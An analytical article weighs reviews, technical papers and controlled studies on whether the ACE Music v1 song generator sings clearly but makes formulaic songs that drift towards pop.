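Yishui began with foreign-language songs: one in English, a Japanese anime theme and a samba. The AI assistant wrote the lyrics, and Yishui gave only a rough description of each style. All three were recognisable almost as soon as the singing started. Later attempts at Thai, Singaporean and Indonesian styles also seemed convincing, though Yishui conceded that he may have missed faults because he didn't understand the words.

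The next round was background music for a restaurant. Yishui found the result very familiar and wondered whether it had also been playing in a clothes shop. This was a joke in a friendly review, but it comes close to the critics' charge. Restaurant owners, however, usually want familiar music that doesn't distract diners.

For the third round, Yishui looked for music that the model might not know, reasoning that anyone can sing pop. The prompts asked for music on little-known African instruments, avant-garde psychedelic space rock, and a sacred chorus. Yishui thought all three turned out rather well.

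Yishui started swaying as soon as the rhythm of the African piece came in, and it seemed like good music to write to. That doesn't establish that the model got the style right, since a generic groove on hand drums would make many people sway. "African instruments" covers a whole continent, from the kora, a West African harp, to the mbira, whose metal keys players in Zimbabwe pluck with their thumbs. Someone who knows mbira music would listen for interlocking parts that combine into melodies neither player is playing alone.

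Yishui enjoyed the purely instrumental space rock and was reminded of early Pink Floyd. This is the most informative of the three verdicts because it includes a specific comparison. Early Pink Floyd is a good match for a prompt requesting psychedelic space rock, so the model seems to have followed the prompt, at least in its general sound.

It is less clear whether ACE followed the prompt in form. Pink Floyd's "Interstellar Overdrive" (1967) opens with a riff, dissolves into several minutes of free improvisation and then returns to the riff. A track with that structure would be good evidence against the charge of rigid structure, but ACE may have copied only the sound, with an echoing guitar and an organ over a regular beat, and kept the pop layout. Yishui's remark fits either possibility. It is also weak evidence of originality, since the prompt asked for something avant-garde and the result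 recalled a band that was avant-garde in 1967.

In the sacred chorus, low voices entered first and the choir slowly spread out above them. Yishui found it thoroughly solemn and joked about feeling spiritually cleansed. So the model didn't produce a ballad, and the choir can't have sounded synthetic enough to spoil the mood. But a stock film-trailer choir also starts low and swells. Advertisers have used Carl Orff's "O Fortuna" for decades to make things seem momentous, and it sounds like church music to many people, although its words are a medieval complaint about bad luck. To tell sacred choral music from an imitation of its mood, a reviewer would need to describe the words and how the voices move, for example whether they follow separate lines, as in a Renaissance mass, or sing block chords.

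At least one of these pieces, the space rock, had no singing, and the African piece seems to have had none either, so ACE's long experience with voices can't explain why Yishui liked them. This is some evidence against the idea that the model has little to offer besides good singing. Yishui didn't post Suno's output for the same prompts, so we can't tell from these pieces whether ACE is better than Suno at such music.

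### Chinese songs and a fast rap

The last round, in Chinese, opened with a song in the style of older Hong Kong pop, which Yishui praised for its period feel. The song was one of the examples ACE chose to display, so it doesn't show what a user should expect.

Yishui then tested ACE's diction with a rap about a Chinese internet meme, packed with as many words as possible. Yishui might not catch every word of such a rap even from a human performer, but found ACE's words quite clear and the hook catchy.

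This is stronger evidence for good diction than the K-pop song, because the task was hard and Yishui knows the language. It is still weaker evidence than a test on listeners who haven't seen the lyrics, because Yishui chose the subject and may have read the words first.

Yishui found the rap clear but concluded that ACE's Chinese songs had more room for improvement than its foreign ones. The reviewer's explanation is that good recordings of singing are scarce, matching lyrics precisely to sound is difficult, and Chinese tones add to the difficulty. Yishui regards this as a problem for AI voices in general, not only ACE's.

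The rap and the reservation are compatible. Rap has little melody to conflict with the tones of the words, so a dense rap mainly tests whether the model can pronounce syllables quickly. A slow Chinese ballad demands little speed and mainly tests whether the melody fits the tones.

A simpler explanation for the reservation is that Yishui could hear the faults in Chinese. Before the rap test, Yishui wrote that faults in the foreign songs could be hard to hear, but that Chinese was different. A reviewer in that position would probably rate the foreign songs higher even if the model sang equally well in every language, and an Indonesian listener might have reversed the ranking.

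### How far to trust the verdict

These tests have much the same weaknesses as the critics' tests. Yishui gave readers the pairs unlabeled but knew the answers, and knew that the later rounds used only ACE songs. In the first of those later rounds, at least, Yishui kept whichever of two songs sounded better. On average, the better of two songs beats two-thirds of what a model would make from the same prompt, so a user who takes the first result should expect something a little worse.

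Yishui posted the songs, so a reader who doubts that the chorus is any good can listen to it.

The article also gives a lot of space to the company's account of itself. It reports that someone told the founder, Guo Jing, that he had no talent for arranging, that he later sang in a band, and that the chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, once played lead guitar in one. ACE says that by September 2026 it had collected, with users' permission, more than three million records of how musicians edit their work. Yishui presents this as a reason to expect further progress but offers no test of how much the records have improved the model.

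One of the company's demonstrations is a medley of Chinese pop classics from around 2000. ACE's team gave the task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which researched eight songs, chose their choruses, matched the tempos and keys, and wrote an 88-bar score. ACE Music turned the score into a five-minute track. The work is impressively organised, and the approach is useful to anyone who wants to plan a long song in detail. But a medley of famous choruses is weak evidence against the charge that ACE Music leans on pop formulas.

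Other Chinese outlets tell the company's story in much the same terms. DoNews, whose column includes no listening test, uses almost the same sentence as 量子位 about musicians who do AI and AI people who really play music. Both outlets and 机器之心 (Machine Heart) give the same mistaken figure of eighteen months for ACE's rise. The shared error suggests that they drew on the same material or on one another, so their agreement about the company's history is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be.

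None of these articles is known to be sponsored by ACE. The DoNews column carries a notice that it gives the author's personal views, but this doesn't rule out payment. Without evidence of payment, the more ordinary worry is that a Chinese company's win over an American rival is an appealing story for a Chinese technology outlet. The column ends with a question to readers about whether the achievement deserves applause.

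Anyone who distrusts the reviewers can repeat the tests cheaply. 量子位 reports that free users can make up to ten songs a day, and a $9.90-a-month plan allows 500. A reasonable comparison with Suno would need about ninety niche-genre songs from ACE. Generating them would take nine days on a free account or less than an hour on the paid plan. Listening to them would take four and a half hours at three minutes per song.

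### Other favourable reviews

机器之心's *登顶全球第一* (2026), published five days after Yishui's review, also includes a hands-on test. Its reviewer started with a ballad about close friends who drift apart and meet again by chance, and liked its catchy melody, gradual build and vivid lyrics. The reviewer added that one ballad isn't enough to judge a model, and that it's more important to test whether the model can handle very different styles.

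A funk song about a perfect day off passed that test. The rhythm guitar, keyboard and slap bass (played by striking the strings with the thumb) fitted together rhythmically, and the arrangement had several layers without sounding crowded. In a K-pop song for a girl group, different voices took turns, the transitions between short phrases were clean, and a low, taunting rap suited the song.

This is evidence against the broadest version of the complaint, that ACE can only make one kind of song. The praise for funk is also about how the instruments play together, not diction. But ballads, funk and K-pop are all popular styles with plenty of recordings, so 机器之心 adds little on niche genres. It does give a second opinion on ACE's K-pop, which impressed both reviewers.

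In October, before ACE joined the ranking, 硅星人 praised an orchestral piece made with ACE Studio, the company's program for professionals. The review said the strings had clearly divided roles, the main melody stood out and the instruments didn't get in one another's way. Orchestral music is far from pop, but the piece doesn't test what ACE Music v1 does with a short prompt. ACE Studio gives its users separate tracks to work on, so whoever made the piece may deserve much of the credit.

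### Whether anyone answered the critics

ACE is not known to have replied publicly to the complaint, and the favourable reviewers don't seem to have been answering it. Yishui introduces a round of unfamiliar styles as a way to give the AI a surprise, or a fright, not as a response to Decrypt, which had called niche genres a challenge four days earlier. Strange genres are an obvious thing to try on any song generator. Users have reacted to the ranking on social media, but no larger test by users is known.

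The reviews are therefore separate verdicts on mostly different songs. Set against the four claims in the complaint, they compare as follows:

| Claim | Favourable reviews | Critical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clear diction | 量子位 found K-pop and dense rap clear, but Chinese songs weaker than foreign ones | Critics grant it; Decrypt praised natural vocals |
| Rigid structure | 机器之心 liked a ballad's gradual build; no known test of unusual layouts | Decrypt called the structure strong; others called it rigid |
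| Diction and structure win rankings | 量子位 credited the team, its method and its data | Critics assert it; no known test |
| Worse outside pop | 量子位 liked all three unfamiliar styles | Decrypt called niche genres a challenge |

Reviewers agree most clearly on the vocals. Yishui and Decrypt's reviewer both called them natural, and the critics who complain about everything else still admit the diction is good.

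Reviewers mainly disagree about niche genres, and different prompts could explain much of the disagreement. "Sacred chorus" lets a model choose the language, period and number of voices, so almost any solemn choir will do. A prompt for math rock that alternates bars of seven and five is specific enough for the model to clearly fail. "Niche genres" also covers many styles, so one reviewer could be right about space rock and another about Gregorian chant.

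Language is another possible cause. If the Russian reviewer used Russian lyrics, then that reviewer and Yishui both found fault with songs in a language they knew well. Yishui was more generous about songs in languages that were harder to judge. Much of the music in Yishui's unfamiliar-styles round had no words, so it couldn't contain language mistakes.

The reviewers may also have wanted different things. Yishui gave the model odd requests, half expecting a mess, and was pleased when it produced recognisable music. A specialist compares a track with the best records in the genre and looks for what it adds. Yishui would be delighted by a space rock track that sounds like early Pink Floyd, while the specialist would rather listen to the band's own early records.

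## What technical papers and controlled studies add

ACE does not appear to have published a technical report on ACE Music v1. Papers on other models that ACE staff helped to build, along with controlled studies of song generators in general, suggest several possible shared causes of clear diction and formulaic songs, but whether any of them applies to v1 is conjecture.

Two papers from September 2026 describe models that, like v1, write a score before they produce sound. *YuE2* lists ACE Studio among its institutions. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from StepFun, another Chinese AI company. Four of the authors work at ACE, including its founder and its chief scientist. The older ACE-Step and ACE-Step 1.5, which ACE developed with StepFun, don't write out notes, so they are better evidence of how the company has trained models to sing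 than of how Symbolic CoT works.

### From prompt to score to audio

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In Symbolic CoT the intermediate step is a score. 量子位 adds only that ACE's score represents notes, beats and chords as symbols. The two related models show how the method can work in practice:

1. The model takes in the prompt and any lyrics.
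2. It writes a score as text, one symbol after another, much as a chatbot writes a sentence.
3. With the prompt and the finished score as its guide, it predicts a sequence of tokens, which are compact codes for short slices of sound. YuE2 uses 25 a second and StepAudio 3 Music uses 50.
4. A final stage turns the tokens into a stereo recording.

Both models write their scores in ABC, a notation that spells out tunes in letters and numbers. A four-bar melody might look like this:

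```
M:4/4
L:1/4
Q:1/4=100
K:C
"C" E G G E | "F" A2 A z | "G" G F E D | "C" C4 |
```

The first four lines set the metre (four beats to the bar), the basic note length (one beat), the tempo (100 beats a minute) and the key (C major). In the last line, letters are notes, a number makes a note longer, "z" is a silence, vertical lines separate the bars, and the names in quotation marks are chords. The second bar is therefore an A lasting two beats, another A lasting one, and a beat of silence, all over an F chord.

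Mathematically, the method splits one large guess into two smaller ones:

P(score and audio | prompt) = P(score | prompt) × P(audio | prompt and score)

The model composes in the first factor and performs in the second. A user who edits the score takes over the first. In *YuE2*'s experiments, such edits changed the intended melody and harmony and left most of the other musical content alone. Someone who wants math rock could, in principle, supply this:

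```
M:7/8
L:1/8
K:Em
"Em" E2 G2 B2 G | [M:5/8] "D" A2 F2 D |
```

The first bar has seven short beats and the second has five, but the audio may not keep to them. Feng and colleagues measured how well their songs matched a written description, but not whether the songs followed individual notes, chords and bars. No such measurement is available for ACE Music v1 either.

The YuE2 team also had the same model make songs from the same prompts with and without writing a score first, and asked experts which they preferred overall. The experts chose the song planned with a score in 49.3% of cases and the unplanned song in 34.6%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the planned song won 59% of the time, which would be a lead of about 60 points on the scale of the vocals ranking. The experts also preferred the planned songs for musicality. If planning helps ACE Music v1 to a similar extent,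 ACE Music v1 may have won votes for reasons that have little to do with diction.

### What a score can hold

ABC notation can express irregular metres as easily as regular ones, and YuE2 places no grammatical constraints on what the model writes. Any bias towards regular songs is more likely to come from the scores in its training data.

Recordings don't normally come with scores, so the YuE2 team used software to transcribe about 346,000 hours of training music. That software learned from examples made by a program that first finds the beats, the starts of bars and the metre, then fits the key, chords, sections and melody to that grid. This should work well for a typical pop song. The opening of an Indian raga performance, the *alap*, has no regular beat, so the software would have to impose one or leave the passage without a usable score. A model trained on many such transcriptions could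 learn to write regular bars even for music that has none. This is an inference about YuE2, and 量子位 doesn't say how ACE obtained its scores.

A score also leaves a lot out. In YuE2, it specifies the melody, harmony, rhythm and form, while later stages decide the exact timing, articulation, tone colour and production. For a ballad, this is like the split between a songwriter and a band. For drone metal, in which a single distorted chord can last for minutes, the score would be nearly empty. The model could still produce a good piece, because the later stages choose the sounds, but planning the notes would hardly help. Pitch can also be a problem, because MIDI is built around the twelve pitches of a piano octave and Arabic music often uses pitches in between. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, calls for extending such formats to non-Western traditions.

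The tokens lose detail as well. StepAudio 3 Music describes each second of music with 50 tokens, each chosen from 65,536 possibilities. This is 800 bits a second, compared with about 1.4 million on a CD. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of making the tokens and chose a single layer. Several layers preserved more of the sound, but a single layer was easier for the model to predict and led to steadier musical development. Making the final stage up to nine times larger brought no consistent improvement, since that stage can't recover what the tokens have left out and has to fill in something plausible.

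Plausible detail is good enough for a snare drum but less suitable for noise music, where the particular texture may be the whole point. A model could therefore be good at orderly songs and poor at some niche genres without lacking musical ideas. Nobody has tested this on ACE Music v1, and it wouldn't explain a failure at math rock, which is easy enough to notate.

### Clear words and the rest of the music

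The best evidence of a conflict between diction and the rest of the music comes from ACE's first open model. Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-Step*, trained it to reduce a total error with two parts:

total error = error in the audio + λ × average mismatch with two guide models

The two guides are a music model and a speech model. The mismatch measures how far ACE-Step's internal description of a song differs from theirs, and λ, which the team set to 1, controls its weight. Without the guides, the singing matched the lyrics badly. But for the last 100,000 training steps, the team cut the speech guide's weight to 0.01 because it had been suppressing the instruments.

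In at least one ACE model, pressure for intelligible words harmed the sound of the accompaniment, not the variety of the songs. The engineers noticed the problem and reduced it. That model's design is also older than v1's.

DiffRhythm, a rival model, comes closer to what the critics describe. It fixes the timing of the lyrics before it generates the music. In ACE's tests it matched the words to the singing very well but got lower marks for musicality, and Gong and colleagues suspect that the rigid placement of the vocals was the reason. If they are right, the clear words and stiff songs had the same cause. But the lower musicality marks are some evidence against the critics' claim that this combination wins rankings.

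The training data may be another common cause. ACE-Step learned from about 1.8 million pieces in 19 languages, mostly English. The team removed low-fidelity recordings and live performances, which often contain unwanted noise. This should help a model learn to sing clearly, but it would also remove much lo-fi punk and free improvisation, and many traditions that have only old or field recordings. Software then labelled the sections of the remaining songs as intro, verse, chorus and so on. A model trained on clean, labelled studio songs could easily learn both good diction and a conventional style, though the team did not test the filter's effect on either.

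For ACE-Step 1.5, the team also built a reward for lyrics, which checks whether the model attends to every word, whether the words come in order, and how confident the match is. According to *ACE-Step 1.5*, the reward's scores correlate more than 95% with people's judgments of how well words and singing line up. The reward suits a solo ballad, but not "Frère Jacques" sung as a round or much Renaissance choral music, because several lines of the text are sung at once. A model trained hard for this reward might learn to avoid such overlapping vocals, though no one seems to have checked.

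Other parts of the training pushed in the opposite direction. The reward for ACE-Step 1.5's planner, the part that chooses the tempo, key and sections, gave 50% of its weight to style, 30% to lyrics and 20% to details such as tempo. It also penalised descriptions generic enough to fit almost any song. The team said it chose the songs for the final stage of training to avoid overfitting to dominant musical forms.

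ACE-Step 1.5's published results, which come from a version without these rewards, suggest that an ACE model can lead on song quality without leading on lyrics. That version ranked first or joint first among eleven models on all five measures of song quality that ACE took from SongEval, an automatic scorer, but only fifth on how well the singing matched the lyrics. Matching the lyrics isn't quite the same as diction, since a singer can mumble the right words.

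### What automatic scores reward

SongEval predicts the ratings that trained musicians would give a song. Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SongEval*, collected 2,399 songs in English and Chinese, nearly all of them by AI models, and had four musically trained people rate each one from 1 to 5 on five qualities. ACE's chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, is one of the authors. The definitions matter here because some of the names are misleading:

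| Quality | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Smooth transitions and a unified emotional tone |
| Memorability | A catchy melody, rhythm or lyrical hook that sticks after one hearing |
| Naturalness | Breathing and phrasing that suit the words and the rhythm |
| Clarity | Sections that are easy to recognise and arranged logically |
| Musicality | Overall enjoyment of the melody, harmony, instruments and voice |

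None of the five qualities is originality. Rating memorability comes close to rating the pop formula's hook, and a clear verse and chorus are a safe way to earn marks for clarity, which refers to song structure, not diction. But the definition of clarity also allows high marks for a novel structure if the sections are clear and make musical sense, so "Bohemian Rhapsody" ought to score well on it.

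Pop makes up about a fifth of the songs, alongside eight other broad genres such as jazz, classical, country and "world music". A scorer trained on them has therefore learned from more than pop, but it won't have learned much about any one tradition from a single category for world music.

Another scorer, Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, includes a rating for enjoyment. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) ran it on ten-second excerpts of piano music. A Chopin waltz scored 7.60 and Ludovico Einaudi's "Nuvole Bianche" 7.41. One of Conlon Nancarrow's studies for player piano, some of which are too fast for human hands, scored 6.40. John Cage's first sonata for prepared piano, which has screws and other objects between the strings, scored 5.96. These scores may reflect a bias against unusual music, but single excerpts are weak evidence, and Hiromi Uehara's version of "Blackbird" scored 6.27,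 lower than the Nancarrow study.

Audiobox also rates production quality, and on that scale Cage scored 7.75 and Chopin 7.50. The choice of rating matters because ACE used Audiobox to filter the training data for ACE-Step. A filter based on production quality would have kept the Cage, but a strict one based on enjoyment might have removed it. The paper doesn't specify which rating the team used.

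Researchers check whether automatic scores agree with listeners by using votes from Music Arena, the academic contest in which people compare pairs of tracks. The test in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) has 1,340 of these pairs. A scorer rates both tracks and is right if it rates the voter's choice higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

*MuseCritic* (2026) found that SongEval agreed with Music Arena votes 70.8% of the time, Audiobox 68.5%, and the paper's own scorer 71.4%. A general-purpose audio model agreed only 53.8% of the time. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for SongEval, 73.9%. Two of them also judged 30 of the pairs without knowing the votes. One agreed with the voters on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). Thirty pairs is a tiny sample, but a good automatic scorer may be about as reliable as another person at predicting what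 a stranger will like.

Such a scorer is still of little use for a close contest. On a separate set of pairs, Kim and colleagues' scorer was right 97% of the time when its ratings of the two tracks were far apart, but only 46% of the time when they were nearly equal. The results for ACE-Step 1.5 show the same problem. SongEval rated it slightly above Suno v5 for musicality (4.67 to 4.62), but it finished below Suno v5 in ACE's own blind listening test. An automatic score therefore can't settle whether ACE Music v1 deserved its narrow lead over Suno v6.

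Kim and colleagues' scorer also hints at what voters care about. They trained it mainly on people's choices between pairs of tracks, then compared its scores with separate ratings of musicality and of how well the music matched the prompt. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with musicality and 0.25 with prompt match. People who choose between songs may mostly ignore the prompt, which would help a model that turns everything into good pop. Or the scorer may be better at detecting musicality than prompt match. Kim and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

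### Measuring originality

ACE once ran a blind test of ACE-Step in which 32 people rated songs for "innovativeness", which the team defined as originality in style, tone colour and structure. ACE-Step scored about 82 out of 100, compared with 70 to 75 for Suno v3, and it scored slightly higher for innovativeness than for musicality. This counts against the idea that ACE's models have always been polished and dull, but the company was testing its own model, against a version of Suno that was already out of date.

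Researchers have no standard way to measure originality automatically. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, found no general framework for evaluating creativity in AI music and proposed one based on value, novelty and surprise. Novelty is how far a piece departs from existing music, while surprise is how often it defies the expectations it sets up. A piece that repeats one bar for three minutes on an invented instrument would be novel but not surprising. A twelve-bar blues with an unexpected chord in every verse would surprise listeners despite its familiar form.

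The distinction is useful because a reviewer who calls a song formulaic could mean either fault. The difference may be hard to hear, though. In an experiment the paper cites, 43 listeners gave novelty and surprise practically the same ratings. The paper's own measures haven't yet been tested against human judgment.

### How training on preferences can narrow a model

Developers often train a working model further on people's choices. Feng and colleagues did this for StepAudio 3 Music with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that people chose. A setting called β limits how far the model moves from its earlier behavior, and a smaller β allows more change.

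A simple case shows what this can do to an unpopular style. Suppose that 10% of a model's songs have an irregular metre when the prompt doesn't specify one, and that people prefer a regular song to an irregular one 60% of the time. If training runs to its theoretical end point, then

odds of an irregular song afterwards = odds before × (40/60)^(1/β)

| β | Irregular songs after training |
|---|---|
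| No further training | 10% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% |

At a setting of 0.1, which is common for language models, a mild majority preference nearly eliminates irregular metres, even though 40% of the choices favoured them. Real training usually stops well before that end point. Developers can also protect unusual styles by asking judges whether a song follows its prompt, because a math rock song in steady four would then lose. The experts who supplied StepAudio's preferences judged both musical quality and how well the music followed the request.

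Jonason and colleagues observed the narrowing in a small model that writes piano scores. They rewarded it for high enjoyment ratings from Audiobox. After 200 rounds, 14 listeners rated its ten-second excerpts about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. The music had a wider range of pitch and loudness, but beats of silence had disappeared. The team then trained it for 1,000 rounds without the restraint that β provides. Audiobox's ratings rose further, but the pieces became much more alike.

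This experiment resembles what the critics suspect, since it trained a model that writes musical scores and listeners liked the results. But the reward was a computer's prediction of people's taste, and variety collapsed only when the researchers deliberately overtrained the model.

Developers can also counteract the loss of diversity. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that accompanies musicians as they play. Rewarding it for good harmony made its accompaniments less diverse. The researchers then trained a second network to distinguish the model's output from real examples and gave the model an adversarial reward for fooling that network. This restored the diversity and kept the harmony.

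Choosing the best of several finished songs is safer than training on the choices. Kim and colleagues had four models, including ACE-Step 1.5, make up to 32 tracks for each of 100 prompts, and kept the track with the highest predicted preference. They checked variety for ACE-Step 1.5 and one other model, and found that the selected tracks became more varied as the number of candidates grew. When they instead trained a different, smaller model on its own highest-scoring tracks, its preference scores rose but its output moved further from a collection of real music, with the measured distance growing from 1.76 to 2.43 at the most aggressive setting.

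ACE has the data for either approach because it collects the choices that ACE Studio users make. It is not known whether ACE trained v1 on those choices, or how heavily.

ACE acknowledges a trade-off between quality and diversity in its earlier models. In the model card for ACE Studio and StepFun's *acestep v15 turbo*, the developers rate the basic version of ACE-Step 1.5 as medium in quality and high in diversity, and the version with further training as high in quality and medium in diversity. The further training used two million selected songs, not people's preferences, and *ACE-Step 1.5* describes its aim as a shift from diversity to closer control. The developers give no numbers for these ratings, but they have little reason to invent a weakness in their better model.

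Suno's split between its dependable flagship, v6, and v6-wild suggests the same tension. Shulman calls v6-wild more varied and suggests that users find ideas with it and then refine them in v6. These are marketing claims, though, and Suno published no measure of variety with them.

### Styles with less music to learn from

*Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) bears on the complaint that quality drops outside pop. The researchers wrote descriptions of the styles of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries and added lyrics, in 147 languages overall. They gave these to the music generators Suno v4, Udio, Mureka v6 and Riffusion, and compared the resulting 73,000 songs with 93,000 real tracks by the same artists. Software converted each track into a list of numbers describing its sound. The researchers then measured the distance between the generated songs and the real ones,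 with a smaller distance meaning a closer match.

The match was consistently worse for regions with less recorded music. On one measure, Suno's distance was 6.6 for North America and 12.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. Most regional genres also matched less well than mainstream ones. The exceptions were styles such as K-pop and southern hip-hop, which have a worldwide audience and plenty of recordings online.

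The weak genres included soukous, a Central African dance music, and Australian pub rock. Pub rock is loud guitar music with a steady beat and big choruses, so a shortage of training examples explains pub rock's poor match better than unfamiliar conventions do. The models may also not have learned what distinguishes it from other rock.

Opera has no such shortage, yet Suno's opera was closer to real pop than to real opera. Its ghazals, songs from a South Asian tradition of sung poetry, were also closer to pop than to real ghazals. Of the six regional genres with the worst results, Mureka's versions of five were closer to pop and rock than to the genre itself. So two of ACE Music v1's rivals had the same pull towards pop in 2025 that critics hear in ACE Music v1. Most song generators don't write a score first, so a model can probably have this fault without writing one.

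*Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five audio-analysis models on six collections of music from around the world and found clear signs of a Western bias. If the software that compares real and generated ghazals represents ghazals poorly, some of the distance it measures between them may be error. Listeners in the study by Solak and colleagues confirmed the drift towards mainstream styles, but only in examples that the team had picked to illustrate it.

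Smaller studies report similar complaints. In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a study of music producers who tried text-to-music models, one participant said the model "fell short" on ethnic genres. Producers also had difficulty getting subgenres, which made them worry that music would become more uniform.

None of these studies included ACE Music v1 or Suno v6. Suno has since changed its training data, and ACE says it covered more than 2,000 styles when preparing the data for ACE-Step 1.5, so either company may have reduced the problem. Researchers could test this by giving both current models the same requests for opera, ghazals and soukous and measuring whether the results are closer to real music in those genres or to pop.
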